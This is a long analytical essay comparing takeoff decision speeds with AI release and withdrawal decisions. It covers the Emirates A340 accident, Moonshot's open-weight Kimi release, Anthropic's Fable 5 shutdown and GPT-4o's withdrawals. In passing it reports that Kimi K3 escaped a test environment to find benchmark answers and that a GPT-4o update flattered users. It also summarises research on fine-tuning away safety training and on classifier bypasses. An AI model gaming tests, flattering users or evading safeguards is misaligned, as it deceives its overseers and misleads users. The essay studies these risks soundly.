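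The crew did properly compare the takeoff speeds in the flight computer with those on the flight plan, but this check could not have revealed the error. The speeds matched because both sets came from the same laptop calculation. After the accident, Emirates made sure every cockpit had two laptops and required each pilot to do the calculation separately.

The wrong figures also looked ordinary. The four pilots flew three models of Airbus, and the aircraft's takeoff weights over the previous two months had ranged from about 150 to 370 tonnes. Seventeen days before the accident, the first officer had flown an A340-500 that weighed 269 tonnes, for which a V1 of 144 knots, a rotation speed of 146 knots and an assumed temperature of 74 °C were correct. The crew told investigators that takeoff figures had become "just numbers" to them.

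### A correct speed and a wrong threshold

The takeoff roll began with 3,536 metres of runway ahead. After 61 seconds, an automatic voice called V1 at a recorded speed of 144 knots, one knot above the V1 figure the captain had entered. The speed reading was accurate and the engines were producing the thrust the crew had asked for, but the entered V1 figure was wrong.

The aircraft should have reached V1 at 149 knots, after 1,710 metres, with 1,826 metres of runway left. It reached the incorrect V1 after 2,418 metres, with 1,118 metres left. The two speeds differ by only 6 knots, but the crew passed V1 about 700 metres further down the runway than they should have. To stop on the remaining runway, the aircraft would have had to brake at a steady 2.5 m/s² from the V1 call, or 2.8 m/s² after the usual two-second margin. It may have been able to, but the laptop had calculated the stop only for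 an aircraft 99 tonnes lighter.

At 143 knots, the crew also could not safely continue the takeoff with the power they had set, so neither half of the definition of V1 held. Even with the correct flap setting, the aircraft could not have lifted off and kept flying below 160 knots.

The captain called "rotate" at 146 knots. The first officer pulled back on the stick, but the nose hardly moved, so the captain called again and the first officer pulled harder. This time the nose rose, but the wings couldn't lift the weight, and the tail struck the runway 265 metres from the end. The captain called for full thrust and pushed the levers forward with 57 metres left. He later said he had realised "something was not right" and had remembered reports of an earlier incident with another Emirates A340.

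The aircraft became airborne three seconds later. Its tail scraped the ground until 148 metres past the end of the runway, and a wheel hit an antenna as the aircraft began to climb. It had rolled 3,652 metres before lifting off, compared with the 2,540 metres it would have needed with a correct calculation.

The ATSB concluded that an overrun was inevitable by the time the captain called for full thrust, but that the result would probably have been much worse without the extra power. At V1, a crew chooses between stopping and continuing with the thrust already set, but this crew had engine power in reserve and used it to make continuing possible.

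About five minutes after takeoff, the crew opened the laptop to plan the landing and saw that the weight was about 100 tonnes too low. They dumped fuel over the sea and calculated the landing three times, using two different references, before returning to Melbourne.

### Why slow acceleration is hard to notice

An airspeed indicator shows how fast an aircraft is moving, but not whether it has taken too long to reach that speed. The Emirates crew had no display of acceleration and no figure for what it should have been. Airlines don't train pilots to check the time or distance to V1. The certification rules assume that the aircraft accelerates at least as fast as the calculation requires. If it accelerates more slowly, it reaches V1 later and further along the runway.

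That leaves the pilots' sense of acceleration, which is poor and gets worse in the dark. All four pilots thought the takeoff felt like that of any heavy A340, although the aircraft's acceleration peaked at 0.125 g. On the aircraft's three previous flights, with other crews, the peaks were, in order, 0.204 g at 324 tonnes, 0.317 g at 246 tonnes and 0.176 g at 267 tonnes. Between the last two, the weight rose by 8 percent and the peak acceleration fell by 44 percent, to less than in the much heavier first takeoff. Crews adjust thrust to the runway and the weather as well as to the weight, so pilots can't learn from experience what a given weight should feel like.

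Even the red lights at the end of the runway were a weak warning. The pilots said it was common to see them at lift-off from some other airports.

### How often crews use wrong takeoff data

As part of its investigation, the ATSB carried out a wider study, *Take-off performance calculation and entry errors*, which found 31 accidents and incidents between January 1989 and June 2009, 11 of them Australian. In the worst, at Halifax, Canada, in 2004, the crew of a 747 freighter used the weight from their previous flight, and all seven people on board died. French investigators had also commissioned a study, LAA's *Use of erroneous parameters at takeoff* (2008), after two tail strikes in Paris. According to the ATSB, the two studies found at least one serious event a year.

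AIN's *Data-entry Errors Impede Takeoff Safety* (2020) describes a later analysis of 49 events that official bodies investigated between 1998 and 2018. Wrong takeoff weights account for nearly 60 percent of them. According to the analysis, the real number of events could easily be twice as high.

These counts include only known cases, and most wrong entries are never counted. SKYbrary's *Use of Erroneous Parameters at Takeoff*, an article in an online aviation safety reference, reports that errors in takeoff data are frequent but that crews catch the vast majority before departure. Other errors go uncaught but do no damage, so the crew may never learn of them. In June 2025, an Airbus A320 took off from partway along a runway at Luton, north of London, with thrust calculated for the full length. The crew noticed nothing, and the airline found the error only when it analysed the flight data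 later that day, the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch reported (the case is listed in AAIB (2026)). An airline that didn't analyse its flight data would have had no record of the mistake.

### Checking acceleration during the roll

A takeoff monitor compares the aircraft's actual acceleration with the acceleration it needs. Engineers have worked on the idea since the 1950s, and inventors obtained more than 30 US patents for such monitors between 1956 and 2007. NASA tested displays for one in a simulator, and the Dutch laboratory NLR and Cranfield University also worked on takeoff monitoring. The ATSB's list of this research includes several prototypes, but no airline could buy a finished system in 2011.

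After an MD-82 overran at New York in 1994, the NTSB asked for a simpler measure, which was to tell crews how long the aircraft should take to reach a given speed. The FAA refused, arguing that such a check might cause unnecessary and dangerous aborts. This objection is serious for a warning near V1, where many crews already stop when they should continue, but weaker for a warning early in the roll, when stopping is still easy.

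In 2011 the European regulator, EASA, said that nobody had shown takeoff monitoring to be feasible. It left the question to EUROCAE, a European body that sets standards for aviation electronics. According to EUROCAE's *New working group*, a group of its experts produced a report in 2015 and recommended reconsidering in three to five years whether a standard was needed. EUROCAE says the group ended in 2015, but other accounts say it ended in early 2017 and had judged monitoring infeasible with the technology and data of the time.

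Airbus' *How to make takeoff safer* (2024) describes a function on Airbus aircraft that checks whether the entered weight and takeoff speeds are consistent before the aircraft moves. It has been available on the A320 family since 2009 and on the A340 since 2013. When Airbus simulated the function with the Melbourne figures in 2010, a warning appeared, because the flight computer held the correct weight and the entered speeds were too low for it. Newer versions also check that the remaining runway is long enough.

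Airbus added a check of acceleration during the roll to the A380 in 2018 and later to the A350. The check gives its alert at 90 knots, according to slides in Eurocontrol's *Take Off Performance Monitoring* (2019). The Melbourne aircraft passed 98 knots with 2,526 metres of runway left, so a warning at 90 would have given the crew plenty of room to stop. But the aircraft was accelerating slowly because of its low thrust setting, and a monitor that compared its acceleration with what that setting should produce might not have given an alert. Honeywell told a meeting of a US standards body that its product already detects low acceleration without using the day's performance figures (RTCA, 2024, minutes). This avoids relying on a wrong entry but presumably makes smaller shortfalls harder to detect.

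The meeting began a second attempt at a common standard. AAIB's *Boeing 737-800, G-JZHL* (2022) had concluded that procedures were not reliably stopping these errors and that only a technical safeguard was likely to. According to EUROCAE, the British investigators had identified 32 similar events in five years. EASA's *NPA 2025-01* (2025) then proposed requiring monitors on new designs of large aircraft and on some existing models still in production. The standard is due in 2027. EUROCAE's *Take-off Performance Awareness and Alerting System (TOPAAS)* gives 31 March as the target for a draft, and the working group has proposed publishing in June (RTCA (2026)).

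The problem still occurs. In April 2025, a Boeing 737-8 began its takeoff at Luton from a different point on the runway than planned, at 82.1 percent thrust instead of the required 85.2, according to AAIB's *Boeing 737-8, G-CRUX* (2026). The crew raised the nose with less than 162 metres of runway left, and the aircraft crossed the end of the runway at a height of 13 feet.

### Testing one configuration and using another

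In July 2026, the British aviation regulator reminded crews that takeoff data are valid only for a specific set of assumptions (UK CAA, 2026). The same is true of a capability threshold in AI, because users may give a model tools, computing time or further training that it did not have in the test. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, it reported that the model solved 72.7 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. With the same weights, the model solved 80.2 percent when extra computation let it make several attempts and a scoring program choose the best. If a developer had required stronger safeguards at 75 percent, only the second result would have triggered them.

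## Kimi K3.1 Pro and the publication of model weights

Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, released its model Kimi K3.1 Pro in two stages. On 23 October 2026 it made the model available through its apps and servers, and it promised in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* to publish the weights by 4 November. It met the deadline by posting them on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, as TechNode reported in *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

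In the twelve days before it published the weights, Moonshot could still have taken the model off its servers, as Anthropic did with two of its models that June, and kept the weights to itself. Once the weights were public, it could no longer withdraw them. Few other steps in AI have so clear a moment of commitment. The October promise was less binding, like a software team's shipping date, and Moonshot could have dropped it with some embarrassment.

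Kimi K3.1 Pro was close to the best model in the world. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that a publicly available closed model had first scored as high on an index of many tests 64 days before Kimi's weights came out. By 3 December, open-weight models' lag had grown to 93 days because no better one had appeared. Epoch AI, a research group with its own index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

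### What Moonshot removed

As Moonshot trained the model further, it got steadily better at breaking into software. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company traced this improvement to security material scattered through the general training data and to security exercises among the tasks it rewarded the model for completing successfully. The company removed both for the open release and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

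Moonshot then measured the effect on a test of its own. The model receives the source code of a real program, such as the Linux kernel, with a recently disclosed flaw, a short hint and the program's usual defences switched on. It has three attempts to make the program run code of its choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives Moonshot's scores, including one for a rival open-weight model:

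| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as published | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

Few developers publish a comparison like this, with and without a safety measure. The measure had little effect, since the model would have gained 57 points on its predecessor without the removal, which reduced that gain by fewer than 10 points. Most of the skill must have come from general programming ability, which Moonshot wanted to keep, or from knowledge already in K3.

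The removal lowered K3.1 Pro's score from above that of DeepSeek's model to below it. This fits Moonshot's stated aim of avoiding pushing the limits of what freely available models can do. However, Moonshot wrote and ran the test itself and chose which rival models to include.

### Why nobody can recall the copies

K3's weights came to 1.56 terabytes, according to the technology blog Interconnected. K3.1 Pro is K3 with more training, so its files are presumably about as large. Downloading them would take about three and a half hours at one gigabit per second, or about 20 minutes at a data centre with ten times the capacity. If Moonshot had changed its mind on the evening of 4 November, complete copies would almost certainly have existed already. Each copy works exactly like the original without any contact with Moonshot, and can be copied again. Hugging Face hosts a third party's copy of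 Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*.

A licence can still influence companies with assets to lose. K3's licence requires firms with more than $20 million in annual revenue to reach an agreement with Moonshot before they sell access to the model as a cloud service. A court can enforce that term against an established cloud provider, but not against a criminal whom nobody can identify.

Hugging Face could delete the files from its site, which would make the model harder to find and stop casual users, but the copies on other people's machines would still work.

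The model's size is a more practical obstacle. It is far too big for a laptop, so running it requires buying or renting a rack of expensive processors. This keeps out amateurs for now, but not governments or well-funded criminal groups.

Publication also removes the protections that run on a developer's servers. These include monitoring, separate programs that screen requests, and bans on users, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models. Only the model's training to refuse harmful requests remains, because it is built into the weights.

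### Whether safeguards survive further training

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Developers use it to teach a model to refuse certain requests, and people who download open weights use it to adapt a model to their work. Both uses change the same weights, so anyone who has them can train the refusals away.

Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish used one graphics processor and less than $200 to undo the safety training of a model that Meta had carefully trained to refuse harmful requests. They reported the results in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023). The altered model refused only about 1 percent of the requests in two collections of harmful prompts, and it kept its general abilities.

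Other researchers have since tried to build safeguards that withstand fine-tuning. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2024) retested two such methods whose inventors had reported success. Small changes to the test, even a different random seed, could make the protection fail. The paper concluded that such tests can easily make a safeguard look more durable than it is.

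Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data has worked better. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered out text that could help someone make a biological weapon, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on the rest. When they tried to put the knowledge back, the models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens (fragments of words) of such text, more than ten times what earlier methods had withstood. Filtering did not make the models worse at unrelated tasks, but they could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it, for example through a search tool.

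Moonshot also filtered its training data, but its task was harder. It started from K3, which could already solve a third of the hacking tasks, whereas the models in *Deep Ignorance* were trained from scratch. Knowledge of dangerous pathogens is also fairly separate from the rest of biology, while breaking into software uses much the same skills as writing and debugging it. Someone who trained K3.1 Pro on the missing material might bring it back to about 90 percent on Moonshot's test, and someone who trained it only for hacking might do better. The 81 percent score applies to the model as published, and Moonshot cannot control how others train it afterward.

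### GPT-2 and LLaMA

In 2019 OpenAI tried publishing GPT-2, a program that continued a piece of text, in steps. In February it released the smallest of four versions and held back the largest because people might use it to mass-produce false news or spam. It released the two middle versions in May and August, and the largest in November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. By then two computer science graduates had trained and published their own equivalent.

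OpenAI could not reverse any of these steps, but each committed it to only a slightly stronger model and left it months to look for problems before the next. The method depends on small steps. Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro 100 days after those of K3, and the score on its hacking test rose from 33 to 81 percent in that one step.

Meta lost the choice of whether to publish its LLaMA weights. In February 2023 it offered them to researchers who applied, and in early March somebody posted a link that let anyone download them. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but the weights stayed in circulation. A developer can therefore pass this point of no return without deciding to, if one recipient is careless or disloyal, or if someone steals the weights.

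### The case for publishing

Some users value open weights because nobody can take them back. A company that builds a product on a hosted model depends on a supplier who may change or retire the model. AISI counts a dependable base among the benefits of open weights. Users can also run the model without sending data to its developer, adapt it to their own work, and pay only for the computing.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes people the large companies would probably not have served. A broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Farmers in East Africa photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a phone signal, because the model is small enough to run on the phone.

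Another argument for openness is that it stops a few companies from controlling the technology. Mark Zuckerberg made this argument in *Open Source AI is the Path Forward* (2024), adding that openness makes the technology safer because many people can examine it. *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List* (Lambert, 2026) calls the essay one of the clearest statements of why Meta published its models. Meta had a commercial interest in making these claims, as closed developers have in disputing them.

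The claim about scrutiny is partly right. Some safety research requires access to the weights, and AISI has a team that does it. But researchers can learn much less from weights than from an ordinary program's source code. Mozilla looked at sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with a full account of how its training data was prepared. Outsiders can test K3.1 Pro freely but still can't see what Moonshot removed.

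### Added risk, compared with what?

Publishing a dangerous model may change little if equally dangerous ones are already available. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) focuses on this added risk, meaning the harm that open weights make possible beyond what people could already do with closed models or a search engine. It argues that critics should measure the added risk and finds that most studies of misuse had not done so.

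Moonshot defends its release on similar grounds. According to Maier, the company argues that K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months, and that defenders also need such tools, for instance to check old code that rarely gets a security review.

The comparison in this defence is weak because a closed model comes with its developer's protections, so it is not a substitute for a model without them. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) tested GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model that can build complete attacks on software by itself. Simple tricks got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time, but the same tricks failed against protected versions of Claude. The researchers work for Anthropic, whose Claude models compete with GLM-5.3. Even so, the difference is what one would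 expect between a model with outside protections and one without.

The fairer baseline is the best model that anyone can already download. By October that baseline was high. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes GLM-5.3 turning security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received them. On Moonshot's test, DeepSeek's open model scored higher than K3.1 Pro, so by that measure the release did not raise the baseline.

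AISI got a different result from a different test. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, calls the model the first open-weight model to reach this level. AISI's ranges are simulated computer networks that a model must break into over many steps, whereas Moonshot's tasks involve one known flaw and a hint. Because a model can rank second on the short tasks but first on the long ones, anyone who claims that a release adds no risk has to specify which ability they mean.

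Price matters as well as the best score. When AISI compared two models on tasks that both solved every time, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task at list prices and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. An attacker with a fixed budget could try about 45 times as many targets with DeepSeek V4-Pro, even though that model can do nothing new.

I also find the baseline gradually rises. K3 scored above the earlier GLM-5.2 when the US and British institutes tested it in July. In September the US institute called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking, and in December K3.1 Pro matched a closed model from June.

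Each developer could point out that its model was only a little stronger than the last one, and none had to justify the large total rise over five months.

### A known moment with no stop after it

Moonshot knew when it would be committed at least as exactly as a pilot knows V1. But a pilot who acts to stop at V1 still has the runway reserved for braking, while a developer who reconsiders after publishing has only until someone finishes the first download. Every check that could change the decision therefore has to be complete before the upload begins.

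The other half of V1 is evidence that continuing is safe despite a specified failure. For open weights, the obvious failure to assume is that somebody removes the safeguards and trains the model to do harm. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tested for this by training the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that this model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level. The trained model may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models.

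This is the closest AI equivalent to cutting an engine during a certification test, and OpenAI says the results contributed to its decision to publish. But they show only that the model added little to the risks that existed at the time, which is a lower standard than showing that it was safe. The results may also no longer hold once somebody finds a better way to train the model.

Moonshot's releases left little time for outside checks. The company launched K3 on 16 July, and NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared a week later. NIST reported that the model's safeguards had not prevented it from attempting attacks in the tests. Moonshot published the weights four days after the assessment appeared. The weights were therefore already public when, according to Constantin, K3 drew scrutiny in August for escaping from a test environment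 to look up a benchmark's answers online.

AISI's results for K3.1 Pro came 46 days after the hosted launch and 34 days after Moonshot published the weights. If Moonshot had waited seven weeks after the launch to publish the weights, instead of twelve days, it would have had the results while it could still decide not to publish. Waiting would not have made every test possible, because testers who use a model through its developer's servers usually can't retrain it as an attacker would. To allow that, Moonshot would have had to give testers the weights privately before publishing them, and trust the testers not to leak them.

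## The withdrawal and return of Anthropic's models in summer 2026

A developer that keeps its weights private can still switch the model off, and in June 2026 Anthropic had to do so at a few hours' notice. It launched Claude Fable 5, its most powerful public model, on 9 June. Three days later the US Commerce Department imposed export controls that led the company to shut the model off for everyone, and users got it back on 1 July.

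Switching a model off does not undo what it has already done or restore any ability to work without it that people have lost. These three kinds of reversal differ greatly in difficulty, and Anthropic's case mainly tested switching models off.

### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released one model under two names. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small group of trusted organisations that use it to find and fix software flaws, while Fable 5 went to everybody. According to *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic had judged an earlier model of this class too dangerous to release, and Fable 5 was the first it offered to the public. Fable 5's safeguards include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block requests that look like hacking.

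Researchers at Amazon found a way past them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. After the government learned of their report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic on 12 June not to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence, and his department threatened the company with criminal charges (PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*). The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off access for all of them.

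| Date (Washington time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic launches Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives the order |
| 12 June, 9:59 pm | Fable 5 stops answering one user's test script |
| 26 June | Commerce lets approved US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide |

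The programmer Simon Willison ran the script, which sent the model a greeting about once a minute until it failed. He published the log in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026), and it shows that the cut-off came 4 hours and 38 minutes after the order arrived. The total stopping time, counted from the launch, was a little over three days, and people spent most of that time finding the problem and arguing about it.

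### Who could order the stop

Anthropic could have withdrawn the model voluntarily at any time. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, says the administration first asked the company to fix the weakness or pull the model, and that the company refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports both this claim and Anthropic's account, in which a tester had found a narrow trick that exposed a few minor flaws. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* mentions other explanations, including claims that the company had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecoms company without White House permission, and suspicions that the order continued an older quarrel over military use of Anthropic's models.

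The government acted through an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence to export something, effective immediately. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told a congressional committee in July that no other department had reviewed the order or was required to (S&P Global (2026)). So one cabinet department could stop a model worldwide without going to court or holding a vote.

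The government's legal power to do this is less clear. Nobody had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model before. Users of a hosted model never receive its weights, and the bureau's earlier rules treat cloud computing as a service outside its jurisdiction. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the rule Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in a few countries, although the order applied to nearly all foreigners. A legal technology company sued on 23 June, arguing that access to a hosted model is not an export.

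A pilot and an airline agree on V1 before the takeoff roll, but Anthropic and the government had not agreed on any comparable threshold. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because it wasn't based on a formal test or accepted threshold, and Anthropic complained that the same standard, applied to everyone, would halt all new releases. The complaint has some merit, because when Anthropic gave the Amazon task to eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, every one produced the same demonstration of how to exploit the flaw. If those tests are right, the shutdown removed very little danger. They don't prove that nobody could have taken the trick further, and Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result. But Kessler had named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation as the part of the Commerce Department that assesses such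 risks, and by Anthropic's account its researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

### What users lost, and what changed

Users lost access to their newest model but kept the older ones. The error message at the end of Willison's log told him to use Claude Opus 4.8 instead. This was an annoyance for people chatting with Claude, but companies that had built Fable 5 into their products first had to find every tool that called the model, sometimes through another supplier. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's advice to such companies, warned that even switching to Opus 4.8 might require new checks against customer contracts and industry rules.

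The loss of Mythos 5 also reduced safety, since its users were defending software with it. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the loss weakened the cyber capabilities of US allies. A crew that stops on the runway is normally safe, but defenders who lose a tool still face attackers who have other tools.

Before the models came back, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time. It also blocks harmless coding requests more often, and Fable 5 passes these to Opus 4.8. This may explain some of the complaints about worse performance that *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes from the days after the return. Anthropic also made promises to the government, including earlier access to new models and their safeguards, staff to help test them, and quick notice of serious bypasses.

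Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, then began drafting a scale for how serious a bypass is. It would score how much the bypass lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it enables, how much effort an attack still needs, and how easily others could find the bypass. If such a scale had existed on 9 June, with an agreed score at which a model must be withdrawn, the two sides could at least have argued about the bypass's score.

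The models can be withdrawn again. Lutnick reserved the right to change the terms of their partial return at any time, and Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the settlement a fragile truce. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has tools to limit a model's spread if they don't follow the government's voluntary process. At the government's request, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 only to selected partners on 26 June, and it got approval for a broad launch in July. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner argues that these steps together amount to licensing without a law. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking, in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, which models the unpublished framework covers and who may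 see it. Members of the House have proposed a bill that would give the Department of Homeland Security an explicit power to order shutdowns after a catastrophic incident (TechRepublic, *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems*, 2026).

### GPT-4o, removed three times

Fable 5 was withdrawn three days after its public release, so hardly anyone had had time to depend on it. OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o, which was the default model in ChatGPT for over a year, is more informative about what happens when a model is withdrawn after people have come to depend on it.

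In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and the new version flattered people, praised bad ideas, and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI's automated tests and a trial with a small share of users had both looked good. Some of its expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but the company launched anyway. It finished releasing the update on Friday the 25th and saw over the weekend that something was wrong. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Few users wanted the update back. OpenAI had a working predecessor on hand, and people had used the update for only a few days.

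On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. This time users objected. Some had built work routines around GPT-4o, and others had grown fond of its manner and described losing it as losing a friend. Within about a day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring it back for paying customers, and it returned. He later called it a mistake to remove without warning models that people relied on for their work.

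OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, after two weeks' notice. The company said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it on a given day by then. Those users protested, but OpenAI did not restore the model.

OpenAI always had the technical ability to switch GPT-4o off, but the disruption this caused varied. It was low in the first days of the April update, high in August after more than a year of use, and lower by February, when most people had moved to a successor. Like Fable's users, who moved to Opus 4.8, they had moved to another AI model, so none of these withdrawals made people do without AI.

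### What a shutdown leaves behind

Anyone who used Fable 5 between 9 and 12 June to find a flaw in a bank's software still knew about the flaw on 13 June. Programs the model had written kept running. A model's abilities can also partly survive its withdrawal, because a rival can collect its answers in bulk and train another model on them, a method called distillation. Anthropic has often accused Chinese developers of distilling its models.

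One advantage of a hosted model is that its developer can keep records. Anthropic requires 30 days' retention of customer data for Fable 5 so that it can look for bypasses it missed (Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026)). Records help find an attacker or warn a victim, but they can't make anyone forget what they learned or undo the decisions people made on GPT-4o's flattering advice that weekend in April.

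### The Collingridge dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described the wider problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Society could easily change a technology while it is new, but doesn't learn what harm it will do until so much has grown up around it that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge gave the car as an example. A British royal commission in the early twentieth century thought the worst thing about cars was the dust they raised on untarred roads. By the time people knew about the smog and the deaths, decades later, they had built their suburbs around driving.

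A V1 is difficult to set for AI deployment because the evidence needed to justify stopping arrives as stopping gets harder. Aviation avoids this problem because manufacturers test emergency stops before an aircraft carries passengers, so they learn most of what they need to know in advance. AI developers also test before release, but some effects, such as the loss of human skill, appear only after millions of people have used a system for months.

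To keep technology controllable, Collingridge advised choosing technologies that are easy to correct and keeping alternatives available, so that a mistake found late can still be fixed. Staged releases, hosted models, and keeping people who can do the work by hand all fit that advice.

### A model of lost skill

In *The enrichment paradox*, Park, Kim and Han (2026) try to calculate when dependence on AI becomes a trap. They estimate that human skill collapses once AI capability passes a critical level, K*, of about 0.85. If they are right, K* would be the closest equivalent to V1 for dependence on AI, so it matters how they arrived at the number.

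Let H be people's skill at some kind of work, from 0 to 1, and D the share of the work they hand to AI. Skill changes over time as follows:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The first half describes learning, which proceeds at a rate α, only on the share of work that people still do themselves (1 − D), and slows as they approach mastery (1 − H). People also learn faster when they already know something, which the factor H + ε represents. The small constant ε, set at 0.01, represents the effect of teaching on someone who knows nothing. The second half describes forgetting, at a rate β, which grows with the share of work delegated and the amount of skill people have to lose.

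A second equation governs delegation. If everyone behaves alike, it is:

dD/dt = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD²(1 − D)

K is the AI's capability on the same scale as H. People delegate more, at a rate γ, while the AI is better than they are, and the parameter δ is the pressure to do what others do. Each equation now affects the other, because delegating lowers skill, which widens the gap between person and machine and encourages more delegating.

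For any K below 1, this system can settle at either full skill with no delegation or no skill with complete delegation, depending on where it starts. To find K*, Park and colleagues simulated 100 people for 200 time steps, with some random variation, at fifty values of K. At first, the simulated people had a skill of about 0.8 and delegated about a tenth of their work. Their final skill was above 0.80 for K below 0.80, but it was 0.594 at K = 0.85, 0.162 at K = 0.90 and 0.045 at K = 0.95. K* is the value of K at which final skill falls most steeply.

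That slope is steep but continuous, and its steepest point moves between about 0.82 and 0.92 depending on the settings for learning, forgetting and social pressure. The starting point matters even more. When Park and colleagues run the equations without random variation, starting from a skill of 0.95 with only 2 percent of the work delegated, skill stays near 1 for every K below 1. So 0.85 applies to a particular simulated population and is not a general limit on AI.

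### Why recovery is slow, and how slow

When skill is near zero, H + ε is also close to zero, so learning nearly stops. With the baseline α of 0.05 and all AI removed, someone at half skill regains about 0.013 per time step, while someone with no skill regains 0.0005, about 25 times less.

Park and colleagues' equation does not support their conclusion that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries to recover. They say that going from zero to half skill takes about 2,000 time steps, and elsewhere give a recovery time of 77.8. Solving the equation gives about 92 steps. The 2,000 figure equals 1/(αε), which assumes that learning stays as slow as it is at zero skill, but it speeds up as soon as some skill returns. If forgetting also runs at 0.05, a value within the range they tested, skill takes 88 steps to fall from 0.8 to 0.01 under complete delegation and 105 steps to climb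 back without AI. A decade of loss would then take about twelve years to repair, or 24 if forgetting were twice as fast.

The main obstacle in the model is that the climb starts only when people stop delegating, and they have no reason to stop while a better AI is available. D therefore stays near 1 and the learning term stays near zero, however long they wait.

That makes compulsory practice the natural remedy. Park and colleagues simulated it at K = 0.9:

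| Tasks done without AI | Final skill |
|---|---|
| No requirement | 0.159 |
| 10% | 0.218 |
| 20% | 0.305 |
| 30% | 0.418 |
| 40% | 0.528 |

They report that the 20 percent rule, roughly one AI-free day a week, preserves 92 percent more skill. It is easy to misread this as preserving 92 percent of it. People who began at 0.8 and end at 0.305 have lost more than three fifths of what they had, and they are well below the line of 0.5 that the paper itself uses for resilience. Only the 40 percent rule gets them over that line. (The figures all assume that the AI also fails in 5 percent of time steps, which forces a little extra practice.)

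### What the data support

The paper's data show how fast people lose skill without practice. Park and colleagues took one measured decline from each of four fields and chose the value of β that reproduced it. For instance, after twelve weeks of working with AI, nineteen experienced endoscopists found 21 percent fewer precancerous growths when they worked without it. One parameter can always be set to match one number, so these fits can't test the equation, as Park and colleagues acknowledge.

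Some of the numbers also measure something other than lost skill. Students who had used GPT-4 freely scored 17 percent lower on an exam than students who had never had it. They were learning the material for the first time, so they may have failed to gain a skill rather than lost one. The paper also treats a 38 percent failure rate among airline pilots on a test of awareness as a 38 percent loss of skill, although a pilot who narrowly fails has not lost all skill.

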